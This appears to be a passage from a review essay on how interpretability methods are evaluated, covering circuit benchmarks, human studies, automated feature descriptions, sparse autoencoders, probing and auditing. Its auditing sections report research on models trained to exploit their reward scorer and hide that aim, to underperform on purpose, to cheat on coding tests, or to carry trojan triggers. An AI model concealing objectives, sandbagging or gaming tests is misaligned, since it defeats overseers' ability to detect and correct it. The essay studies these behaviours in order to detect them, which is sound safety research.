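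Mueller and colleagues trained another model to contain a specific circuit so they could check the methods against a known answer. The best method distinguished the true circuit's connections from the rest with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores.

These results are decent evidence that the field has made progress, because the good methods beat random circuits by a wide margin on several models. They don't show that the benchmark removes parts in the right way. As Mueller and colleagues expected, methods did best when they searched with the same kind of replacement activity that the benchmark uses. A separate part of the benchmark tested how well methods locate single concepts, such as the carried 1 in addition. There, features from sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few learned features) were no better than ordinary neurons.

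*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined several existing methods and scored 2.43 on the first measure for GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score 1, so the team's circuits favoured the right answer roughly 2.4 times as strongly as the model did. Such circuits may help someone find the parts that support a behaviour, but they do not describe what the model does. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and did especially well on the second measure.

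An entry in this competition is a list of connections, or a score for each connection. Teams don't have to explain what the connections do, so a circuit can get an excellent score even if nobody understands it.

### Whether people can predict what a unit responds to

Researchers in Tübingen, outside the group that wrote *Zoom In*, tested how well feature visualisation helps people understand the parts of a network. Olah had helped develop this method, and the essay used it as evidence. The method repeatedly adjusts an image to make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible, often producing a dreamlike pattern, such as one of fur and snouts.

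In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people synthetic feature visualisations for a unit in InceptionV1, then asked them which of two photographs would make the unit respond more strongly. For comparison, they gave people ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit instead of the visualisations. They treated the task as a form of forward simulation and credited the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim.

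People chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. This experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same main result and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Units the researchers had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

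The visualisations clearly helped, but showing photographs, a much simpler method, helped more. The comparison somewhat favours the photographs, because the test images were photographs too. Olah and colleagues also had a different reason to use visualisations, which is that they should be especially good at showing what causes a unit to respond. Photographs that activate a unit may share something by coincidence, such as grass behind every dog, whereas everything in a synthetic image is there because it made the unit respond.

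Some of the same researchers tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They covered part of an image and had people predict the effect on a unit, a task close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim called counterfactual simulation. They found no evidence that feature visualisations let people do this particularly well, or helped more than much simpler aids.

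In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the photograph test to nine networks and 767 units. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people, and about 76,000 responses passed their quality checks. Photographs helped more than visualisations for every network where they compared the two. People scored about 80% with photographs on every network, and the newest networks were, if anything, harder to understand than InceptionV1.

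Those scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which people compared the photographs that activated a unit most and least in the whole collection. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used photographs that drew slightly less extreme responses, from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Accuracy fell sharply when people had photographs as aids, and fell nearly to the level of guessing when they had visualisations. People had learned what triggers a unit's most extreme responses but much less about how the unit usually behaves.

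This is a problem for anyone who labels a neuron "dog detector" after looking at its top images and then builds a circuit from such labels. It is less of a problem for Olah and colleagues' best examples, which rested on seven kinds of evidence and extensive study, while these participants had a few pictures and little time. The tests also covered single units, not circuits, and relied on the assumption that each unit has its own meaning, which Olah and colleagues already knew was often false.

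### The truth of a claim and its readability

In the 2017 taxonomy, the photograph tests are human-grounded because lay people did a simplified task. Removing parts of a network is harder to classify. It looks functionally-grounded because it needs no participants, but like a deletion score, it measures faithfulness instead of serving as a proxy for a test with people.

A defender of circuit research can reply that this is the right test for the claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to match the evaluation to the claim, and Wang and colleagues claimed that certain heads cause a certain output, which crowd workers couldn't confirm or refute. A false account is also useless however clear it is, whereas readers can learn to understand a difficult true one later, as biology students do.

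Circuit researchers usually claim more than causation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". Removing heads from GPT-2 small can show that those heads matter, but not that other people can understand and use the explanation about crossing out a repeated name.

Circuit researchers try to keep circuits readable mainly by preferring small ones. Size is then a proxy for readability, as sparsity was in Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 taxonomy, and it needs the same validation with people. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Mueller and colleagues tested whether people understand a smaller circuit better.

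Interventions therefore meet the 2017 standard for the causal half of the claim, arguably better than most earlier work did, but leave the other half to the researchers' own judgment. Researchers can test the two halves together. When Wang and colleagues predicted that a second "Mary" would confuse the model, they were doing forward simulation with themselves as the participants. The hand-built curve detector was a harder test of the same kind. The missing test would give other people only the written account of the circuit and ask them to predict what the model will do.

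### A framework that includes people

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, propose tests of this kind. Their framework for evaluation has five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness.** The importance that a method assigns to a part should match the effect of changing it.
- **Completeness.** The parts should account for most of the behaviour.
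- **Stability.** The findings should survive a new random start or a reworded prompt.
- **Causal validity.** The parts should be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour and should not affect everything else.
- **Human interpretability.** People should understand the explanation and be able to use it.

For the last dimension, they suggest giving people an explanation of a mechanism and having them predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The score is

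P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

By this formula, feature visualisations raised the accuracy of Borowski and colleagues' participants by about 32 percentage points and photographs raised it by about 42, since people with no reference images did little better than guess. Barez and colleagues also suggest testing whether people can find the cause of a model's error, propose a fix that works, and agree on what an explanation means.

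Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five dimensions, including the unfavourable results. They also complain that the field rewards persuasive explanations and pays too little attention to whether they are faithful. This criticism is fair for much of the work on single features, but the circuit benchmarks have the opposite fault. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, a range that should be read alongside Miller and colleagues' results.

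Barez and colleagues acknowledge that studies with people are slow and expensive, and that an explanation may be clear to a specialist in interpretability but not to a doctor. Zimmermann and colleagues had estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1, a small network by current standards, would cost about $25,000. The framework makes some allowance for these difficulties. For assessing the human interpretability of circuits, it lists descriptions of the circuit and the trade-off between its sparsity and how much it explains, both of which a researcher can report without recruiting anyone.

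## Language models as substitute readers, from 2023

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 with people would have cost about $3.60 a unit. Researchers can now extract millions of units from a single language model, and testing a million at that price would cost $3.6 million. Since 2023 they have mostly used other language models to read explanations.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces so many features

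The large numbers come from sparse autoencoders, which researchers built to deal with neurons with several meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This happens possibly because a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few features are active at a time.

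A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those combinations. Researchers run text through the language model and record one layer's activity as a list of numbers, x, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The autoencoder learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and gives each one a strength f, which is zero or more, so that

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a fixed offset. Training minimises

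‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, and λ sets the penalty for using features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activity (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity exactly from 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 of the third direction alone, for a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the option with the lower penalty, which has one active feature instead of two.

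Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and extracted between 512 and 131,072 features, depending on the size of the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 researchers were doing the same with models that had billions of parameters.

Nothing in this training refers to meaning, so the features have no names. Someone has to read the text that activates a feature to work out what it responds to.

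### One model describes a neuron and another predicts it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had automated this step a few months earlier for ordinary neurons. Their method, developed at OpenAI, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the text excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
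2. A model receives only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activity on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

The following example uses invented numbers. The top row shows a neuron's real activity on "Snow fell on the harbour", and the rows below show what a model might predict from two different descriptions of the neuron.

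| | Snow | fell | on | the | harbour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | – |
| Predicted from "winter weather" | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Predicted from "the sea" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.00 |

To get the score, subtract each row's average (3 for the real activity, 3 for "winter weather"), multiply the two rows word by word, add up the products and divide by the spread of both rows:

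55 / √(44 × 80) = 0.93

This is forward simulation with a language model as the participant and one neuron's activity as the output to predict. Using new text prevents the description from containing the answers, a flaw that Hase and Bansal had to fix in their experiment with students.

The example also shows how forgiving the score is. "Winter weather" gets 0.93 even though it completely misses the neuron's response to "harbour".

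OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports scores for GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. A low score is hard to interpret because GPT-4 may have described the neuron badly or the neuron may have no short description.

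High scores were also unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests whether a neuron responds to all the texts that fit GPT-4's description and no others, and whether changing the neuron's activity affects how the model handles that concept. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activity had little or no such effect.

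### People's ratings of learned features

Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgment. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored features and neurons blind. Jermyn looked at text from the whole range of each unit's activity, to avoid judging a unit only by its most extreme responses. This produced scores for 412 parts of that range across 162 features and neurons. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. For features it was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

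Anthropic's model Claude then did a version of the prediction task and was also significantly better on features than on neurons. The gap of 12 to 0 is so large that the result probably doesn't depend on one person's taste. But a single rater, who was also an author, can't show whether other people would arrive at the same explanations.

Google DeepMind's *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used more raters to look for a smaller difference, between a new design of autoencoder and the standard one. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another, without knowing which design each feature came from. They looked at text that activated each feature and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable. When these answers are scored as 2, 1 and 0, the new design averages 0.13 higher, with a 90%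 confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The paper reasonably concludes that the new design's features are at least comparable to the standard ones.

In both studies the rater thought of an explanation and then judged it. Unlike the language model in Bills and colleagues' method, the rater didn't have to use the explanation to predict anything. The test without people was stricter in this respect, and the human ratings were closer to "you'll know it when you see it".

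### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting activity token by token takes a lot of computation, and most features are inactive on almost all text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed simpler tests that mostly measure whether a model can identify when a feature is active at all. In detection, the model gets a description of the feature and several passages, and picks the passages that activate it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model picks the passages where the feature is active on the marked tokens.

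With the open model Llama 3.1 70B, detection cost an estimated $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing $676. The cheapest version of the original test cost about $3,600.

Using both detection and fuzzing helps. Suppose a feature responds to the word "return" only in articles about investing, but its description is just "the word 'return'". The description will score well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but worse on detection because it also fits passages about returning home.

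Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 passages of text. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for the original test and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 descriptions, these differences could be due to chance, but all three correlations are far higher than those Liedeker and colleagues found for most scores of counterfactual explanations.

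However, the people rated how well a description fitted a passage, while the models had to predict where the feature was active. Ratings were a poor guide to performance in Hase and Bansal's experiment, so agreement with people's ratings is weak evidence that a prediction test is valid.

Paulo and colleagues also found that descriptions based only on a feature's strongest responses were more specific but failed more often on its weaker ones. Scoring those descriptions only on the strongest responses would hide these failures. In their scoring, descriptions from Llama and Claude were about as good as a human's, so the gap between models and humans that OpenAI reported in 2023 seems to have mostly closed.

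### Good scores from random networks

A description can be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using a randomisation check like the one Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on these networks' activity, and had Llama describe and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

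At the largest model size, 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model random noise instead of words, and the scores dropped nearly to chance.

This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which word it received. An autoencoder can then find a feature that responds only to the word "span", and Llama can describe that feature perfectly and predict its activity, although the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens. In random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

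Bricken and colleagues had already partly answered this objection. They shuffled the weights of their own small model and also found features for single tokens, including "span" and "file". But they couldn't make much sense of the other features, and concluded that training creates a richer structure than the text alone. Heap and colleagues agree that automated scores separated random from trained networks in that case, and also found a clearer gap in their own smaller models. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders learn anything from trained networks.

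Another reply is to test a feature's effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score measures whether a description fits the text that a language model writes after someone turns the feature up. Features from a trained autoencoder scored clearly higher than features from a randomly initialised one. The score also identified features that the other tests miss, such as one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the text that activates it.

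In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In their mildest version, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability on a test similar to detection, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They also did about as well as normal ones at changing single facts in the model, such as which country Paris is in (0.73 compared with 0.72).

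"Close" overstates how tightly the directions were restricted, though, because the rule let each one move up to 37 degrees. In a space with over 2,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always about 90 degrees apart, so the autoencoder could still learn a lot within that limit. Stricter versions did worse. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the part that decides when a feature is active, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The experiment is still a good reason to compare every new autoencoder with a restricted one. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders.

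### Whether better scores bring better results

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. Developers had mostly judged designs by how accurately they rebuild a model's activity with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues found that improvements on this measure did not reliably lead to improvements on others. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was slightly worse at rebuilding activity but did best on most measures of whether features match single concepts and keep different concepts apart.

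The machine interpretability score could also mislead. As autoencoders grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, the score generally rose for every design, but a fault called absorption also got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may be active on 95% of such words but not on an arbitrary 5%, because narrower features are active on those instead. "Words beginning with S" would still be a good description by most tests, but anyone using the feature as a detector would miss cases for no visible reason.

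Some of SAEBench's other measures are less trustworthy. One uses a classifier that identifies people's professions but has learned to rely on gender. It measures how much the classifier improves when researchers switch off the features most related to gender. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that scores on this measure could fall during training, so that an untrained autoencoder looked better than a trained one. This weakens the case for Matryoshka but doesn't remove it, because the design also led on measures that Chanin did not reject. Even the sound measures don't directly test practical use, since none of them involves a person trying to complete a task.

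### How steady a simulated reader is

A language model that replaces human participants should at least give results that don't depend on incidental details of the set-up. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times, and the machine interpretability score barely varied, with an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. But the score couldn't reliably distinguish four variants of the Matryoshka design. Chanin also couldn't check the score against artificial data with known features, because artificial features have no meaning to put into words.

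Individual features vary a lot around the average. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives their results for Apertus-8B, the larger of two language models. A value near 1 means features kept their scores relative to one another, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor.

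| What changed | Activity prediction | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of example passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Source of the text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Rewording a description made little difference to activity prediction or detection scores, which suggests that they depend on the description's meaning. But drawing a new random sample of passages changed the ranking of features almost completely. On either test, the ten best features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, so picking a model's "most interpretable" features this way is largely random.

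Low values can also arise when the features are about equally interpretable, because there is then little lasting difference to detect. That explains the fuzzing result less easily, since the features kept their order under rewording in the other two tests. Fuzzing matched people's ratings best in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, but here it was the only test whose results changed strongly under a rewording that should not matter to a human reader.

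Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the scores are repeatable, not whether they measure interpretability. Testing the latter would require giving the same descriptions and passages to people and to language models, and checking whether both succeed and fail on the same features. Neither van der Ben and colleagues nor Chanin included people.

### Human limits and the 2017 definition

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy, these tests are functionally-grounded, although they copy the design of a human-grounded experiment. They use the model's success as a proxy for a person's, and that proxy needs validation.

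A good score means that a reader with the model's knowledge and capacity could use the description to predict roughly when a feature is active. This makes scores useful for weeding out bad descriptions among millions. A person might not be able to make the same predictions, because people have much less memory and patience. The experiments with aliens and apartment prices showed that extra detail easily slows or confuses them.

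These limits affect a language model less. If a description listed 3,000 words and the feature's usual response to each, a model could look up every word and might score close to 1, but hardly anyone could use the list without a computer. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current scores don't account for length, although they think shorter descriptions are generally more useful. The standard methods ask for short descriptions, so the problem is small now, but it would grow if developers trained models to write whatever scores best.

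Whether a description is useful also depends on what the reader knows. Bricken and colleagues found features for Hebrew script and for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A language model or a programmer would understand the description "base64", but most people would not.

By the 2017 definition, a description that only a model can use is not interpretable, because the terms have to be understandable to a human. It may still be useful, for example in software that raises an alarm when it detects a certain feature. A defender could add that people don't need to understand the description if they can ask the model what it means, but then the model's answer is the explanation, and somebody would have to test whether people can use it. For some features there may be no good answer, because a neuron could represent a concept that humans don't understand or have words for, as OpenAI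 pointed out in 2023.

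## Judging interpretability by what it finds and fixes

A feature that nobody can describe might still help an engineer find a fault. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued for judging interpretability tools as engineering tools, by how well they do a practical job. He and his colleagues also pointed out that such tools had rarely found a previously unknown bug. Researchers have since planted flaws for the tools to find, and compared the tools with methods that do the same work using fewer resources.

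### Planted flaws in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 flaws called trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A trojan makes a network give a particular wrong answer when an input has a particular trigger. To create one, the researchers altered or relabelled a tiny share of the training images, such as one in 3,000.

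Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph. For example, a smiley emoji made the network label the photograph "bullfrog". Another four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, which made the network label a photograph redrawn in that style "ice cream". The last four were ordinary objects in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network label it "cicada". The pasted pictures and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have given little sign of the triggers.

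A saliency map can reveal a trigger only if the user already has an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on such images, and most still struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the pasted-in triggers.

The main test used nine methods that produce images meant to reveal a trojan's trigger without needing an example of it. Casper and colleagues divided 1,000 people into ten groups. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, people picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

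No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The group that saw all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods was generally successful at revealing the styles. Pictures of what activates the network's inner neurons helped less than pictures of what activates the output for the wrong answer, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a fault by studying neurons one at a time.

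Survey participants chose from a list of eight options, which an engineer looking for a real bug would not have. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real bugs may be harder to find. But an engineer might learn more from the images than the participants did.

### Hidden aims in language models

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a similar contest with a language model. They trained the model to exploit the system that scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it.

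This is good evidence that an audit can work, but weaker evidence that it needs interpretability. Semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning without looking inside the model, was a good baseline in the same contest. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than the team had realised. An auditor who can't see the training data doesn't have that option. In another 2025 contest, teams limited to sending inputs and reading outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

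People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. Each version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and combined each way with two kinds of training not to confess, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

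The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of an investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and continuing plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
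| Chat, and making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and choosing how the model's replies begin | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools don't examine the model's internals, and they relied on a wide range of prompts written by another language model. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same tools did no better than chat.

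Five tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by almost 4 points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

The autoencoders had one clear success. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder's features. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the tools that don't look inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, among 12 in total, while developing their tools, so the results may overstate how well all of the tools work.

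In other cases the agent had the evidence but didn't use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had a similar problem with heat maps.

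Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit, because brief training on one behaviour leaves traces that might not appear when a model acquires a hidden aim more gradually.

### Audits of released models

Developers have begun to use these tools on models they release. Anthropic analysed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity during its safety audit of the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the best-validated uses of interpretability. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested. In that work, simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity, was more effective than complicated methods.

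Nobody can score such an audit like a game, because the right answer is unknown. If the auditors find nothing, the model may have no hidden aim, or they may have missed it. Auditors from outside the company usually can't use these tools. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they can generally send an unreleased model inputs and read its outputs, but can't see its internal activity.

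### Steering compared with asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interpretability methods can control what a model writes. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, taken from a public list of autoencoder features with automatically written descriptions. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

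A language model gave each answer a 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and an answer with a 0 on any of the three gets 0. A model that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0.

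Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. Some of the average results were:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | – |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
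| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

The last three rows show where the autoencoders failed. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the failure at detection came from the descriptions, not the features. But a program that only counts words did almost as well at detection, and choosing the feature this way didn't improve steering.

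In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that *AxBench* had underrated autoencoders. They matched autoencoder features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With tags from several of the forums, steering came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench* but still trailed prompting.

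The reply shows that a well-chosen feature can control a model much better than Wu and colleagues' results implied, but it doesn't quite show that autoencoders match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their new, simpler labels than on the original concepts, so LoRA might have too. They also selected the features that worked best, whereas a user who wants a particular concept may not find a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

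### Probes with and without autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict something about the text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected autoencoders to help with difficult probing tasks. If a few of an autoencoder's features correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses only those features should need less data and be less affected by misleading data.

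Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets and imagined a practitioner who tries several ordinary methods on each, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then tests it on new data. They added autoencoder probes to the options and checked whether the test results improved. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Results didn't improve meaningfully with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. For datasets with wrong labels or test examples unlike the training ones, they compared autoencoder probes directly with logistic regression, and the autoencoder probes did no better.

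One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", shows how a probe can fail on unfamiliar examples. A person would expect a feature with that description to work in any language, but it detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text and only 0.64 after the text was translated into French.

Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The Anthropic researchers had combined information from every token of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team copied the Anthropic approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising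 results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline, although they "really wanted SAEs to win".

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in detecting harmful requests, a task with an obvious safety use. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks.

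An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, contrary to the team's expectation. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, which shows that the reconstruction had lost some of the information.

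Smith and colleagues decided to make basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, though they still saw some use for autoencoders. They had discovered from the features that all the questions in an early version of their data were harmless, so a probe could have learned to look for question marks. They fixed the data before the comparison, which helped the linear probe as well, so the final scores didn't reflect the autoencoder's most useful contribution. Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar flaw in one of their own datasets, where AI-written text was more likely to end in a full stop, but a linear probe could reveal that too.

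Marks objected that the experiment tested the wrong claim. Even if an autoencoder split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not work better on new prompts. On this view, the result counts against a theory about which classifiers generalise well. Marks also thought that when a method that uses no interpretability wins, people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, not only of autoencoders.

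Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that the decision rested on several failures together, including those on steering and probing, and on known defects such as missing features. Nanda argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for them should not be so hard.

Both have a point, but later evidence supports Nanda on autoencoders. Marks thought probing had left one claim untested, and Korznikov and colleagues tested it on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

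Another participant in the discussion suggested that a fairer test would be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. A linear probe learns the human concept of "harmful" from labels, but the model may have its own concept that only resembles it. An autoencoder might find the model's version, which could be better for predicting the model's behavior. This test would again be forward simulation, and it better matches the claim that autoencoders help people understand models.

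### Usefulness, curiosity and action

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* at the end of November 2025. The team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and now works on specific safety problems. It measures progress on "proxy tasks", which researchers can score today and which stand in for a later safety goal. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only when those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but for a limited time and with a proxy task at the end to check the result.

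In an essay the following month, David Bau defended curiosity, arguing that researchers should study what interests them because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Olah and colleagues had made a similar argument from the history of the microscope. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the point with the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

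The historical argument is correct about Newton, but it is selective, because people tend to forget the curiosity-driven programmes that led nowhere. It also gives a laboratory no way to decide when to stop. The pragmatic policy does, but a laboratory that follows it may stop too early. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability has drawbacks its competitors don't, so comparing it with them will select research that raised the score rather than research that produced understanding.

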